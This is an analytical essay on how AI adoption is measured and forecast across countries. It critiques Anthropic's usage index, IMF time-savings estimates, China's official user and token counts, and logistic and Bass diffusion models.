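Hours of use are the easiest measure to compare with ordinary work. Anthropic puts average use of Claude Code, its programming agent, at 20 hours a week per user. But a faster model does the same job in less time. An agent can also work while its user is asleep, so analysts have to decide whether to count the user's hours or the agent's.

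Counting messages is a better way to measure the use of AI in conversations than the use of agents. In its June report on the use of Claude, Anthropic (2026) found that a typical blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in its chat app and Cowork (an agent for office work), but a single prompt in Claude Code. By message count, a writer who switched to Claude Code would appear to use AI 92 percent less while producing as many posts.

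Counts of tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, include the work agents do unattended. But they measure computation, which is only loosely related to value. In the June report, conversations about pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens as those about statistical assistants' tasks, although pharmacists earn nearly three times as much. Building an app took more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, and a typical explanation took about a fifth as many as the median. Anthropic's count also includes the model's internal reasoning, so a new model that reasons for longer raises the total even if people give it no more work.

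Spending puts different companies' products in one unit, but it depends on price as well as use. If the price of a token falls by 80 percent and use triples, spending falls by 40 percent. People who pay a flat monthly fee, or nothing, can also use AI far more without spending more.

Tasks are closest to what an economist would like to count, but people don't agree on what one task is. For example, Claude Code splits a programming job into many small requests, and Anthropic's classifier labels each request as a separate task (Anthropic, March 2026).

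Chatterji and colleagues measured intensity of use in four ways, because no single measure captures it. Larger American public companies were more likely to adopt ChatGPT Enterprise, but they had fewer messages, tokens and weekly users per employee. Messages per active user hardly varied with company size, so larger companies seem to use ChatGPT Enterprise less per employee mainly because a smaller share of their staff use it.

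Within companies, early-career workers sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average active user, while executives sent fewer. Experienced workers may need fewer attempts to get a useful answer, so the difference doesn't show that early-career workers get more out of AI.

Counting users rather than messages also changes which uses look important. Chatterji and colleagues used a classifier to sort 8.7 million messages from 973 organisations into 60 task categories. Market research, legal work and financial tasks each reached a large share of users but made up a fairly small share of messages. Writing and technical work dominated the message volume.

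The study covers one product and excludes personal accounts and the API, the interface developers use to build a model into their own software. It also gives no figures by country.

### Anthropic's AI Usage Index

Anthropic does publish figures by country. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, introduced a ratio called the AI Usage Index:

index = country's share of Claude use / country's share of working-age population

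A country with an index of 1 uses Claude in proportion to its population. In August 2025, the index was 7.0 in Israel, 4.57 in Singapore, 3.62 in the United States, 0.27 in India and 0.20 in Nigeria. The figures come from random samples of about a million conversations in the Claude chat app.

Anthropic's *How Australia Uses Claude* (2026) reports that Australia had 1.6 percent of Claude traffic in February 2026 and an index of 4.1, meaning that its share of traffic was 4.1 times its share of the reference population. Its share of the reference population was therefore about 0.39 percent. Australia has only about 0.33 percent of the world's people aged 15 to 64, which suggests that the reference population leaves out countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, such as China.

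The index compares countries with one another, so it can't show whether overall use is growing. Australia's index was also 4.1 in August 2025. *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026) cites traffic estimates that visits to the Claude website nearly doubled between the two measurements. Over the same period, Australia fell from third to seventh in the ranking because other countries' indices rose.

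The index also depends on how popular Claude is compared with its competitors:

index = AI use per person relative to the average × Claude's share of AI use relative to its average share

If Claude's share of AI use in Australia were twice its average share, an index of 4.1 would mean that Australians used AI in general only about twice as much as average. Microsoft's figures suggest such differences may matter. The United Arab Emirates ranked first in those figures for the share of people using AI in early 2026, but it was not among the top seven countries for Claude use per person.

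Claude use has become more concentrated geographically. By February 2026, the top 20 countries accounted for 48 percent of use adjusted for population, up from 45 percent. Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026) reports that the Gini coefficient rose from 0.46 to 0.50, where 0 means equal use per person in every country. Within the United States, use became more even across states, and their Gini coefficient fell from 0.37 to 0.29 in six months.

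### Does income explain the differences?

People in richer countries use Claude more. Appel and colleagues found that 1 percent higher GDP per working-age person goes with 0.7 percent more use per person. At that rate, a country ten times as rich as another would have about five times as much use per person (10^0.7 is about 5), but only half as much per dollar of income.

Anthropic's January report (2026) says that uneven adoption "remains well-explained by GDP per capita". An essay published the following week, *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026), disputes this. It divides the countries into three equal groups by income and fits a separate line to each. Among the 37 middle-income countries, 1 percent more income went with 0.44 percent more use, compared with 0.71 percent across all countries, and income explained only about 17 percent of the variation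 in use.

That 17 percent is weaker evidence than it looks, because incomes vary less within an income group and so explain less of the variation there. Suppose income explains 70 percent of the variation across all countries, and that countries are evenly spread along a logarithmic income scale and divided into three equal groups. Each group then has a ninth of the overall variance in income, while other factors vary as much as before. Income would explain about 21 percent of the variation within each group, even if the relationship were the same in all three.

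The lower slope isn't conclusive either. With 37 countries and 17 percent of the variation explained, the 95 percent confidence interval around 0.44 runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.8, which includes 0.71. The author got almost the same slope using data from a few months earlier, but those data cover largely the same countries, so they add little evidence.

The essay's other objections are stronger. Claude has a small share of the consumer market, and people in a country with a low index may prefer ChatGPT. Income also correlates with education, internet access and office work, any of which could be the real cause. Some of the country data are also odd. The Seychelles, for example, had an index many times higher than similar countries, probably because connections from people elsewhere were routed through it.

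Australia's states and territories show no link between income and use. Western Australia has the highest output per person, much of it from mining, but its usage index relative to the rest of the country is 0.68, compared with 1.20 in New South Wales. Eight regions are too few for a firm conclusion, and the Northern Territory's index of 0.12 is based on about 16 conversations.

Income is a good predictor of which countries use Claude more, but it poorly predicts differences between countries with similar incomes, and nobody has shown that it causes higher use.

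### Delegated and collaborative work

Anthropic also classifies how people work with Claude. A conversation counts as automation if the user hands over a task with little further input, or only passes back results and corrections. It counts as augmentation if the user is learning something, developing a piece of work with Claude, or asking for feedback.

Automation rose from 41 percent of chat conversations in January 2025 to 49 percent in August, then fell to 45 percent in November. Over the same period, augmentation fell from 56 to 47 percent, then rose to 52 percent, and it reached 53 percent in February 2026, according to PPC Land.

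Some of these changes may come from the classifier, which is itself a Claude model, rather than from changes in use. When Appel and colleagues reclassified the August conversations with an older model, the automation share was 45 percent instead of 49. That difference is as large as the fall Anthropic reported between August and November.

People in countries that use Claude less tend to delegate more to it, even after adjusting for the mix of tasks. According to Anthropic's summary, automation falls by roughly 3 percent for every 1 percent increase in use. That can't be right, because raising use by a third would then eliminate automation. The underlying regression probably shows a fall of about three percentage points for each one-point rise in the usage index.

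The country figures cover only the chat app. In the August 2025 sample of API traffic, 77 percent of use was automated. A country whose firms mostly use Claude through their own software will therefore appear to use it less, and more collaboratively, than it does.

### Sorting conversations into tasks

To find out what people use Claude for, Anthropic has a Claude model match each conversation to the closest task in O*NET, a U.S. government database of occupations and the tasks they involve. Researchers can then link each task's occupation to wages and employment. In February 2026, tasks from computing and mathematical occupations made up 35 percent of chat conversations.

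The occupation attached to a conversation is often not the user's. Most conversations in the education category involve help with coursework, so a student's homework counts as a teacher's task. In Anthropic's June survey of Claude users, 23 percent of respondents were managers, but management tasks made up only 4 percent of sessions. In February, 42 percent of chat conversations were personal, but the classifier put only about 4 percent under "none", its label for conversations that match no occupational task. It must therefore have assigned most personal conversations to an occupation.

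Privacy rules also make countries harder to compare. To protect users, Anthropic omits a task from a country's figures if too few conversations there involved it. Fan and Nguyen found that 29.4 percent of conversations in the country data have no task listed, compared with 2.7 percent in the global data. The rule affects countries with few users most, because only their most common tasks pass the threshold. Even Australia, with about 16,000 sampled conversations, has just 171 distinct tasks listed, compared with 3,258 worldwide.

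### Who saves time, and what the time is worth

Fan and Nguyen's study, an IMF working paper from July 2026, uses these data to ask whether AI saves time mainly in well-paid occupations. They rank nine broad occupational groups by their wages in each country and calculate an AI concentration index. A simple version is

index = 2 × sum of g(R − 0.5)

Here g is an occupation's share of the hours that AI saves, and R is the position of its middle worker, from 0 to 1, when all workers are lined up from the lowest-paid occupation to the highest. The index is 0 if time savings are proportional to employment and approaches 1 if they all go to a small group in the highest-paid occupations. In the United States, professionals account for 84 percent of the hours saved and have an R of about 0.77, so they contribute about 0.45 to the index.

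Fan and Nguyen report 0.49 for the United States, 0.78 for Kenya, 0.84 for India and 0.98 for Tanzania. Their formula weights each group by employment twice. Without the second weighting, the American figure would be 0.44.

The privacy rule is a more serious concern. In 20 of the 81 countries with three rounds of data, every conversation with a known task fell into a single occupational group. If that group is small and well paid, the index will be high. Some of the extreme concentration in poor countries may therefore reflect small samples. The index also misses some occupations. Technicians make up 17 percent of American employment but show no AI use in these data, because the conversion from American to international job categories puts their tasks under professionals.

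Fan and Nguyen also estimate what the saved time is worth:

value per year = conversations per week × hours saved per conversation × hourly wage × 52

Modifying existing software, for example, makes up 4.276 percent of the classified conversations. If people have 800 million AI conversations a week worldwide, about 34.2 million of them involve this task. Claude itself estimates that the task takes 3.54 hours without AI and 0.30 hours with it. Valuing the 3.24 hours saved at the American wage of $50.89 an hour gives $5.64 billion a week, or $293 billion a year. The same calculation for every task, using each country's own wages, gives $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4 percent of GDP in the 86 countries covered.

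Fan and Nguyen's dollar estimate depends heavily on a figure of 800 million AI conversations a week, which nobody has measured. They start from an outside estimate of 18.9 million monthly Claude users, then assume that half of them use it on any given day and have three conversations each. This gives about 200 million Claude conversations a week, which they divide by an assumed market share of 25 percent to reach 800 million. Varying these assumptions moves the dollar estimate between $1.6 trillion and $6.1 trillion.

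The true uncertainty is wider than that. Claude has 3 to 4 percent of chatbot web traffic, and using 3.5 percent as the market share would raise the estimate to about $19 trillion, or a quarter of GDP. Fan and Nguyen prefer a 25 percent share because they regard the conversations as mostly professional. But Anthropic classified 54 percent of chat conversations that February as personal use or coursework, and their formula values those at occupational wages too. If these conversations are worth as much on average as the rest, excluding them would cut the total to about $1.2 trillion, or 1.6 percent of GDP.

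The estimates of hours saved are also doubtful. Fan and Nguyen recalculated the total using the ends of the published confidence intervals and got $2.5 to $2.9 trillion. But those intervals don't account for a consistent bias in Claude's estimates, such as doubling every saving, or for people who would never have done the task without AI. The total averages about $65 per conversation, which seems high given that people also use the product to look up recipes and sports scores.

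Leaving out API use, however, lowers the estimate. Fan and Nguyen's rough figure for Anthropic's API alone is another $1.14 trillion. They call the $2.7 trillion figure indicative and say that saved time doesn't automatically become output. I would treat it as an illustration of the method rather than a measurement.

The estimate grew from $1.2 trillion in August 2025 to $2.7 trillion in February 2026, mostly because visits to Claude's website rose. Fan and Nguyen assume that Claude's market share stayed constant, so if Claude was gaining customers from competitors, they have overstated the growth of total AI use.

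### What Claude's customers can show about a country

For older technologies, economists measure intensity by a country's total use from all suppliers, adjusted for income and for how late the country adopted the technology. Anthropic's index is the closest of these measures to that concept, but it covers only one supplier, so it can misrepresent a country's total use. It also adjusts only for population and combines the number of users with how much each one uses AI.

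The ratio of time saved to GDP takes account of income and is meant to cover every supplier. But Fan and Nguyen apply the same 25 percent market share everywhere, so differences between countries still come from Claude's users alone. Those users are unusual. About 30 percent of respondents to Anthropic's June survey worked in computing and mathematical occupations, compared with 4 percent of American workers, and only 12 percent of the respondents whose usage Anthropic analysed were women.

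Large gaps are still informative. Americans used Claude 18 times as much per person as Nigerians in August 2025. Microsoft estimates that the share of people using AI in 2025 was about three times as high in the United States as in Nigeria, though its Nigerian figure is a regional average. Together, these figures imply that Claude use per AI user was about six times as high in the United States. Americans may use AI more heavily, or more of them may choose Claude, and comparable figures from OpenAI and Google would be needed to tell which.

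## Which country AI use belongs to

Anthropic's usage index assigns each conversation to the user's country, while surveys of firms assign AI use to the firm's country. The two methods agree for most requests, but they disagree more often as people work across borders and rent computers abroad. Some AI use doesn't appear in either source.

### One request in five countries

Suppose a translator in Kenya works for a publisher in Germany. She sends a page of text to an AI model developed by a Chinese company. The model runs in a Malaysian data centre, on chips owned by a Japanese company. A measure of AI use could reasonably assign her request to any of the five countries.

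| Count the request in the country of | Country | Figures that follow this rule |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Kenya | Household surveys, Anthropic's usage index |
| The employer | Germany | Surveys of firms |
| The server | Malaysia | Data-centre statistics |
| The chips' owner | Japan | Records of chip ownership |
| The model's developer | China | Rankings of models by use |

Any of these rules gives the right world total if every country follows it, but a mixture doesn't. If Kenya counted by user and Malaysia by server, the request would appear twice, and if they did the reverse, it wouldn't appear at all.

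A productivity forecast should assign AI use to the country whose GDP includes the work. If the translator is a freelancer, her translation is Kenyan output that Germany imports, so her AI use should count as Kenyan. If she is on the publisher's payroll, the translation is part of German output even though she works from Kenya, so her AI use should count as German. The server's location affects only where the data centre's own income is counted.

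For a treaty, the server's location is usually the most useful basis for assigning use, because a state can regulate the data centres on its territory and let inspectors into them. But a limit on how many chips a state's companies may hold anywhere would require knowing the owner's country. A limit on training would require knowing where the developer trained the model, which none of the five rules shows.

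China Daily's *Tokens are China's next goldmine* (2026) describes a scheme in the port city of Shantou, where servers began answering requests from users in parts of Southeast Asia in April 2026. The electricity, servers and models stay in China, and only the output crosses the border. A survey of users would attribute this use to Southeast Asia, but a count of what Chinese servers process would attribute it to China.

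### China's official count of users

China is the hardest country to cover with foreign data, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their products there and most people use Chinese apps. The OECD's measure, which counts visitors to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, would put China's AI use close to zero.

The main official count comes from the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), a state body that surveys internet use. CNNIC's *第 57 次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2026) puts generative AI users at 602 million in December 2025, or 42.8 percent of the whole population, including infants, although the report's underlying count of internet users starts at age six. The headline figure is given without a stated requirement for how recently or how often someone must have used AI.

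The table combines CNNIC's counts with official figures for tokens.

| Date | Users, millions | Share of population, % | Tokens per day, trillions |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 249 | 17.6 | just over 1 |
| June 2025 | 515 | 36.5 | – |
| End of 2025 | 602 | 42.8 | 100 |
| March 2026 | – | – | 140 |
| June 2026 | over 700 | over 50 | over 500 |

The June 2025 count is from Xinhua's *China's generative AI users double to 515 mln* (2025). Xinhua's English report on the latest figure, *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026), presents it as a plain count, but the agency's Chinese report, *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人* (王, 2026), introduces it with a phrase meaning "according to estimates".

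Microsoft's estimate for China is far lower. *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) lists the 30 leading countries for late 2025, and China is not among them. In the 30th country, 26.5 percent of people aged 15 to 64 used AI, so China's share can't have been higher. China has about 970 million people of that age, so it had at most about 257 million users by Microsoft's measure. Even if 100 million of CNNIC's 602 million users were under 15 or over 64, the rest would be 52 percent of the working-age population, about twice Microsoft's maximum.

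Replacing Microsoft's number for China with the adjusted CNNIC one would add at least 245 million AI users to the world total. In a world working-age population of about 5.3 billion, that would raise Microsoft's estimate of the share using AI in late 2025 from 16.3 percent to about 21 percent.

A private count falls in between. The analytics company QuestMobile found 499 million monthly users of AI-native apps in May 2026, up 85.4 percent in a year, according to TechNode (2026). If growth was steady, there were about 370 million in late 2025. QuestMobile counts AI plug-ins and phone makers' built-in assistants separately. Adding people who use only those would bring its total closer to CNNIC's.

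Microsoft's figure for China is probably low in large part because of phone use. CNNIC found that 99.6 percent of Chinese internet users go online by phone, while only 32.5 percent use a desktop computer and 31.2 percent a laptop. Microsoft extrapolates from Windows computers, which works poorly for a country where people use AI mostly through phone apps.

The Chinese sources also disagree about growth. CNNIC's official count rose by roughly 36 percent between June 2025 and June 2026, less than half QuestMobile's rate. This may be because many people who had used AI occasionally, or inside other apps, became monthly users of a dedicated app. CNNIC would have counted them in both years, but QuestMobile only in the second. CNNIC's count is therefore reasonable evidence that several hundred million Chinese people have used generative AI, but weak evidence of how many use it regularly.

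### Counting tokens in China

China's National Data Administration also publishes the number of tokens that models process each day. According to the Fujian government (2026), the administration's head gave the figures for the start and end of 2025 and for March 2026 at a conference in April. The June figure is less well documented, because 证券时报's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* takes it from state television and names no agency.

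Daily token usage measures how much models process, not how many people use them, as TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) points out. Between the end of 2024 and June 2026, users nearly tripled while tokens rose about 500-fold. Tokens per user rose from about 4,000 a day to about 700,000, far more than anyone could type or read.

Chatting makes up very little of this total. Users in QuestMobile's data opened AI apps an average of 92.7 times a month, or about three times a day, for about two minutes each time. If each use consumed 5,000 tokens, the 499 million users would account for about 8 trillion tokens a day, less than 2 percent of the total. Most of the rest presumably comes from agents and company software, which reread long documents and their own earlier output at every step. *The PRC’s Token Economy Takes Shape*, an article from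 the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, cites a Chinese bank's estimate that one agent task uses 10 to 100 times as many tokens as a chatbot session.

The official figures also don't fit together well. *指数级增长 2025年我国词元调用量约21100万亿* (刘 and 刘, 2026) reports a total of 21,100 trillion tokens for 2025, an average of 58 trillion a day, and describes the growth as exponential. But steady exponential growth from 1 trillion to 100 trillion a day would average only 21.5 trillion, and even linear growth would average 50.5 trillion. Either most of the growth came early in the year, or the annual total covers services that the daily figures leave out.

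The recent jump is suspicious too. Daily tokens rose by 40 percent between the end of 2025 and March 2026, then more than tripled by June. Agents or a wider definition could have caused this. *国内Token日均消耗量2026年6月约500万亿，为2025年12月近4倍* (2026), a machine-written news summary from 金融界, reports that a state research academy gives the same 500 trillion for June and calls it nearly four times the December level. That implies at least 125 trillion in December, a quarter more than the National Data Administration's figure.

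One company's figure also casts doubt on what the national total covers. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reports that ByteDance's assistant Doubao was using more than 120 trillion tokens a day in March, when the national total was 140 trillion. If both figures covered the same use, less than 20 trillion would be left for Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek and everyone else. ByteDance probably counts some use that the national figure excludes, perhaps its own internal use or requests from abroad.

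The agency's survey rules don't settle the matter. 国家数据局's *全国数据资源统计调查制度* (2025) describes an annual survey of data resources that covers only mainland China. Provinces report on the organisations located in them, while large central state enterprises report through their headquarters. Private companies that use data are included only if they have revenue above 100 million yuan and their own computing facilities. The forms have entries for an organisation's computing power and number of models but not for tokens, so the agency must have collected the token totals in another way or changed the forms later. Standards for counting tokens were still under discussion in June 2026, according to the Jamestown article.

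### The "AI Plus" targets

China's government has also set targets for the spread of AI. In August 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" policy. A Peking University report on the digital economy quotes the policy as seeking the "broad and deep integration" of AI with every industry. The policy calls for the penetration rate of new-generation smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030.

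The text doesn't define the penetration rate. It could be a share of people, firms or devices, and a phone with a built-in assistant might count even if its owner never opens it. CNNIC's 50 percent is the share of people who use generative AI, which may not be what the 2027 target measures, so it doesn't show that China is 20 points short of that target.

An official of China's industry ministry said in 2026 that more than 30 percent of larger manufacturers were using AI, according to Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026). "Larger" means annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan, or nearly $3 million. The figure is not comparable with Eurostat's, because Eurostat sets its threshold by number of employees and the Chinese figure was published without the question that firms answered.

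### Where people use Chinese models

Microsoft's report on 2025 is the main source on where people use DeepSeek. It puts DeepSeek's market share at 89 percent in China, 56 percent in Belarus, 49 percent in Cuba and 43 percent in Russia. Microsoft estimates that DeepSeek use is two to four times as high in Africa as in other regions, and attributes this to the chatbot being free and to promotion by Chinese companies such as Huawei. DeepSeek gets little use in North America and Europe, and hardly any in Israel or South Korea.

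These shares presumably come from the same Windows data as Microsoft's user estimates, but the report doesn't specify whether they are shares of users, visits or time. The Chinese figure is hard to believe as a share of all AI use. In QuestMobile's data for May 2026, DeepSeek had 130 million monthly users, Doubao had 382 million and Alibaba's Qwen had 167 million. DeepSeek therefore reached only about a quarter of the 499 million total users, a total smaller than the sum of the three because many people use several apps. The two sets of figures are several months apart, but that can hardly explain such a difference. Microsoft either doesn't track the other Chinese apps or sees little of them on computers.

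A product can also have a high market share in a country where few people use it. If market share is measured by users, a 20 percent share for DeepSeek in a country where 9 percent of people use AI means that 1.8 percent of people use DeepSeek. In Norway, where 46.4 percent of people used AI in late 2025, a 4 percent share would mean about the same proportion. The ranking of countries by market share mostly shows where American products are unavailable or expensive.

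Other evidence on Chinese models groups use by the developer's country, so it doesn't show where the users are. Programmers can use OpenRouter to send requests to many companies' models. China Daily reports that Chinese open models rose from a tiny share of OpenRouter's tokens in late 2024 to nearly 30 percent in some weeks of 2025. According to Xinhua, by late July 2026 Chinese models had processed more tokens there than American ones for 13 weeks in a row. In September, Yicai Global's *China’s AI Users Top 700 Million as Adoption Rate Exceeds 50%* (2026) reported that Chinese models held the top six places in a global usage ranking.

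OpenRouter's customers are programmers who want to switch between models, often to save money. Companies that buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google don't appear in its data, and neither do most people who use chatbots. Its rankings are good evidence that Chinese models have become popular with these programmers, but not that they are the most used worldwide.

Downloads are even weaker evidence. Xinhua cites an official who said that Chinese open models had more than 10 billion downloads worldwide. That is more than the world's population, so the total must include many repeated and automated downloads. Conversely, a company can download a model once and use it to serve a million customers.

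### Which gaps better surveys could close

Surveys could help most in the countries that American companies don't serve. A survey in China like the one Bick and colleagues ran elsewhere would show how much CNNIC's count depends on its definition. The obstacle is mainly political, since China requires a licence for surveys on behalf of foreign organisations.

Rerouted traffic is harder to correct. People can reach a blocked service through a virtual private network, or VPN, which makes them appear to be in another country. If 400,000 people in China connected through Singapore, they could add about ten percentage points to a traffic-based estimate of the share of Singapore's roughly 4 million working-age residents who use AI, though they would be only about 0.04 percent of China's working-age population. Human Rights in China, a campaign group, found evidence that few people in Xinjiang use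 VPNs, but could not tell whether blocking or fear was the reason (HRIC, 2026). Xinjiang is under unusually tight control, so VPN use there may not resemble VPN use in Shanghai.

People may not admit to using a VPN in countries where using one is risky. Survey researchers can get around this with a list experiment. They show half the respondents a list of four harmless activities, and the other half the same list plus using a blocked AI service. Respondents say how many of the activities they have done, but not which ones. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.1, about 10 percent have used a blocked service. The method needs large samples because the difference between two averages is a noisy estimate.

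Figures on AI use miss some of the AI inside other products, a gap that can be partly fixed. A questionnaire can ask about search summaries, phone assistants and office software by name, but people can't report AI they don't know is there, such as a model that sorts their complaint to a bank. The companies that sell such products could count the AI requests. They could also record the country of the user, the paying customer and the server for each request, and publish separate totals by user, customer and server country. No one would then have to choose a single rule for assigning use to a country, although small countries' figures might have to be left out to protect privacy.

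When people run open-weight models on their own machines, the developer receives no usage data unless someone adds software to send it. Researchers can survey firms about whether they run such models, and many firms would have no reason to hide it. But a firm or government that wants to conceal its use can decline to answer or give a false answer, and researchers can't check with the developer, which has no record of the use.

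Military and intelligence use is missing from Western figures for Western countries too, since computers on classified networks don't send usage data to Microsoft. Chinese statistics may include some of this use without identifying it. The National Data Administration's survey instructs secret defence plants to enter their public names instead of their military designations, so their computing power could be included in a national total that doesn't show how they use it. Better questionnaires can't fix this, because the organisations that have this information are legally required to keep it secret.

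## Forecasting how far AI use will spread

The simplest way to forecast AI use is to fit an S-shaped curve to the figures so far and read off later values. This works if AI use follows such a curve, if the early figures are enough to determine that curve, and if the figures keep measuring the same thing. All three assumptions are doubtful for AI, but a forecast for next year depends on them much less than a forecast for 2035.

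### Three futures from the same two figures

Microsoft estimated that 15.1 percent of the world's working-age people used generative AI in the first half of 2025 and 18.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026. A logistic curve has a start, a speed and a ceiling, and two figures can't determine all three. A forecaster can therefore choose almost any ceiling and find a curve that fits both figures.

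With a ceiling of 30 percent, ln(P/(30 − P)) rises from 0.013 to 0.518, which gives a speed of 0.505 per year. With a ceiling of 80 percent, ln(P/(80 − P)) rises from −1.458 to −1.180, which gives a speed of 0.278. The last column of the table shows a curve whose ceiling starts at 30 percent and rises by five points a year, as might happen if AI keeps improving.

| Years after the first figure | Ceiling of 30%, % using AI | Ceiling of 80%, % using AI | Rising ceiling, % using AI |
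|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.1 | 15.1 | 15.1 |
| 0.5 | 17.0 | 16.9 | 16.9 |
| 1 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| 2 | 22.1 | 23.1 | 23.0 |
| 3 | 24.6 | 27.9 | 27.7 |
| 5 | 27.8 | 38.6 | 38.0 |
| 10 | 29.8 | 63.1 | 65.4 |

Halfway between the two figures, the curves differ by about 0.1 points. After ten years, the first two differ by 33 points, or about 1.8 billion people in today's working-age population. (The midpoints of Microsoft's two periods are really 13.5 months apart. With that spacing, the curve with the 80 percent ceiling reaches 59 percent after ten years instead of 63.)

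The figures in between don't settle the matter. Microsoft reported 16.3 percent for the second half of 2025 and 17.8 percent for the first quarter of 2026. At their actual dates, these figures are 0.1 to 0.5 points below both fixed-ceiling curves, which are only about 0.1 points apart.

Forecasts improve only slowly as the data series gets longer. In *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort (2026) simulated 10,000 noisy logistic curves with a known ceiling and fitted each one using only its early part. When the curves had reached 5 percent of their ceiling, the median estimate of the ceiling was 40 percent of the true value. The estimates remained too low until the curves had reached 30 to 40 percent of the ceiling, but the estimated speed was about right throughout.

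Nonlinear least squares, a more common fitting method, did worse because its estimates varied so widely. The median estimate was 70 percent of the true ceiling, but the middle half ranged from a fifth of the true ceiling to 20 times it.

These results are hard to apply to AI because a forecaster would have to know the true ceiling to know how far to trust an estimate of it. If the ceiling is 80 percent, the world is 24 percent of the way there and the estimate will probably be too low. If it is 30 percent, the world is 63 percent of the way there and the estimate should be fairly good. Microsoft's world series also has only four observations, while Wagenvoort's simulations used 50 each.

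### Finding a ceiling outside the curve

Data on internet access and digital skills can narrow the range. Microsoft's first-quarter report estimates that 90.1 percent of people in the Global North and 65.7 percent in the Global South have internet access, and that 70.1 percent and 48.2 percent, respectively, have digital skills. Weighted by population, about 71 percent of the world has internet access and 53 percent has digital skills. A ceiling of 80 percent would therefore require more people to get online. But neither figure is a firm limit, because internet access is still growing and people with few digital skills may be able to use AI by speaking to it.

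A world ceiling of 30 percent looks too low. Use in the Global North had reached 28.8 percent by the second quarter of 2026 and was still rising. If use there reached 60 percent, that ceiling would mean that the Global South stopped at about 22 percent, only six points above its current level.

In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) collected data on 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and tested how well each one's spread could have been predicted from its early data alone. They used a Bertalanffy–Richards curve, which adds one parameter to the logistic so that growth need not be fastest at half the ceiling. With the parameter value that suits most technologies, growth is fastest at about 46 percent of the ceiling and slows a little more gradually than it sped up. Forecasts were typically accurate to within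 a factor of two, even when they were made decades ahead from a starting point of 5 percent of the ceiling.

This record is impressive, but it doesn't rule out the ceiling problem. A forecast of 43 percent for AI use in ten years would be within a factor of two whether actual use turned out to be 30 or 63 percent. The 120 technologies also all succeeded. According to Wagenvoort's thesis, the team kept only series that covered a complete S-curve, so the results can't show how often a promising technology stalls early.

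Growth in the fastest countries might at least set an upper limit on global growth. *Rethinking S-curves for policy-driven energy technologies* (2026) finds that peak growth in front-runner countries is a reliable upper bound for worldwide growth in energy technologies. If the same is true of AI, the limit is loose. AI use has risen by 12 or 13 percentage points a year in both the United Arab Emirates and South Korea, compared with about three worldwide. At the faster rate, worldwide use would reach about 70 percent by mid-2030.

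### When the measure is use rather than users

The finding that the logistic curve fits poorly in 53 percent of cases comes from a test by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2008) on measures that include intensity of use, such as computers per person or tons of steel. Comin and Mestieri report that the test began with 5,678 pairings of a technology with a country. In 1,291 of them, the data started too late to show any curvature, and in another 466 a better technology was replacing the one measured. That left 3,921 pairings in which to judge the fit.

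In 454 of the failures, the estimated speed was negative even though the technology wasn't obsolete. Cars per person fell in Tanzania, for example, because the population grew faster than the number of cars. In 202 cases the curve implied that a country had adopted the technology before its invention, and in 336 it put adoption implausibly late. The largest group, 1,098 cases, involved technologies whose ceiling kept rising, including cars, televisions, personal computers and payment cards.

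These curves failed to describe histories that had mostly already happened, and forecasting is harder than describing the past. Comin and Mestieri instead fit a curve with no ceiling.

Forecasters therefore have no good reason to assume that messages, tokens or hours of AI use will follow a logistic curve. Assuming a constant growth rate is no better. China's official count of tokens rose fivefold in the first half of 2026, and three more years at that rate would multiply it by more than 15,000.

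Even for shares of users, an S-curve that fits the data well doesn't show that adoption must follow it. *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions* (Tankwa, 2026) argues that S-curves are regularities in data rather than causes, and that using them carelessly turns contested processes into "stories of inevitability". Trajtenberg's *The Diffusion of Innovations* warns that assuming a logistic curve can badly bias estimates of speed, and proposes a measure that needs no curve, based on the average gap between the dates when different users adopt a technology. This measure is a safer way to compare how quickly past technologies spread, but it doesn't predict the level at which use will stop growing.

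### The Bass model

Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, published a model in 1969 that separates two reasons for adopting a product. If F is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted, then

growth in F = (p + qF)(1 − F)

Here p is the effect of outside influences such as advertising and news, and q is the effect of imitating other adopters. Typical published values for consumer goods are about 0.03 per year for p and 0.38 per year for q. With these values, 3 percent of the eventual adopters join per year at launch. At the halfway point, the rate is (0.03 + 0.38 × 0.5) × 0.5, or 11 percent per year.

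Unlike the logistic, the Bass curve starts from zero on a definite day, so a forecaster can use the launch date as an extra data point. If worldwide AI use was zero when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, it rose by about 6.5 percentage points a year until early 2025 and by 3.3 points a year after that. A Bass curve with any positive amount of imitation can match this slowdown only if its ceiling is about 26 percent or lower, which is a strange result.

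But Microsoft's own figures show growth speeding up again, from 2.4 points a year during 2025 to about 4 in early 2026, and growth can't speed up on a curve that is close to its ceiling. It seems more likely that early curiosity caused a burst of growth, and that growth picked up again as the products improved. The model also assumes that people adopt once and never stop, whereas Microsoft counts only those who used AI in the period. It still needs a ceiling too, so it doesn't remove the main difficulty.

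### A product that changes every few months

If people adopt a product once its benefits exceed its costs, the ceiling on adoption is the share of people for whom that will ever be true. A better or cheaper version raises that ceiling. Someone who has no use for a chatbot that writes emails might well want one that files a tax return, and a model that handles Amharic well is useful to people who got nothing from an earlier version.

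*Toward a new AI winter* (Roman and Bertolotti, 2026) builds this into the logistic model by giving each technology its own ceiling, which rises as long as related technologies, added together, are more developed than it is. A technology can therefore level off and then start growing again when a related one advances. The model is theoretical and gives every technology the same parameters, so it can't predict AI's ceiling, but it shows why a plateau may be temporary. When the model includes investment, too much of it can produce booms and busts.

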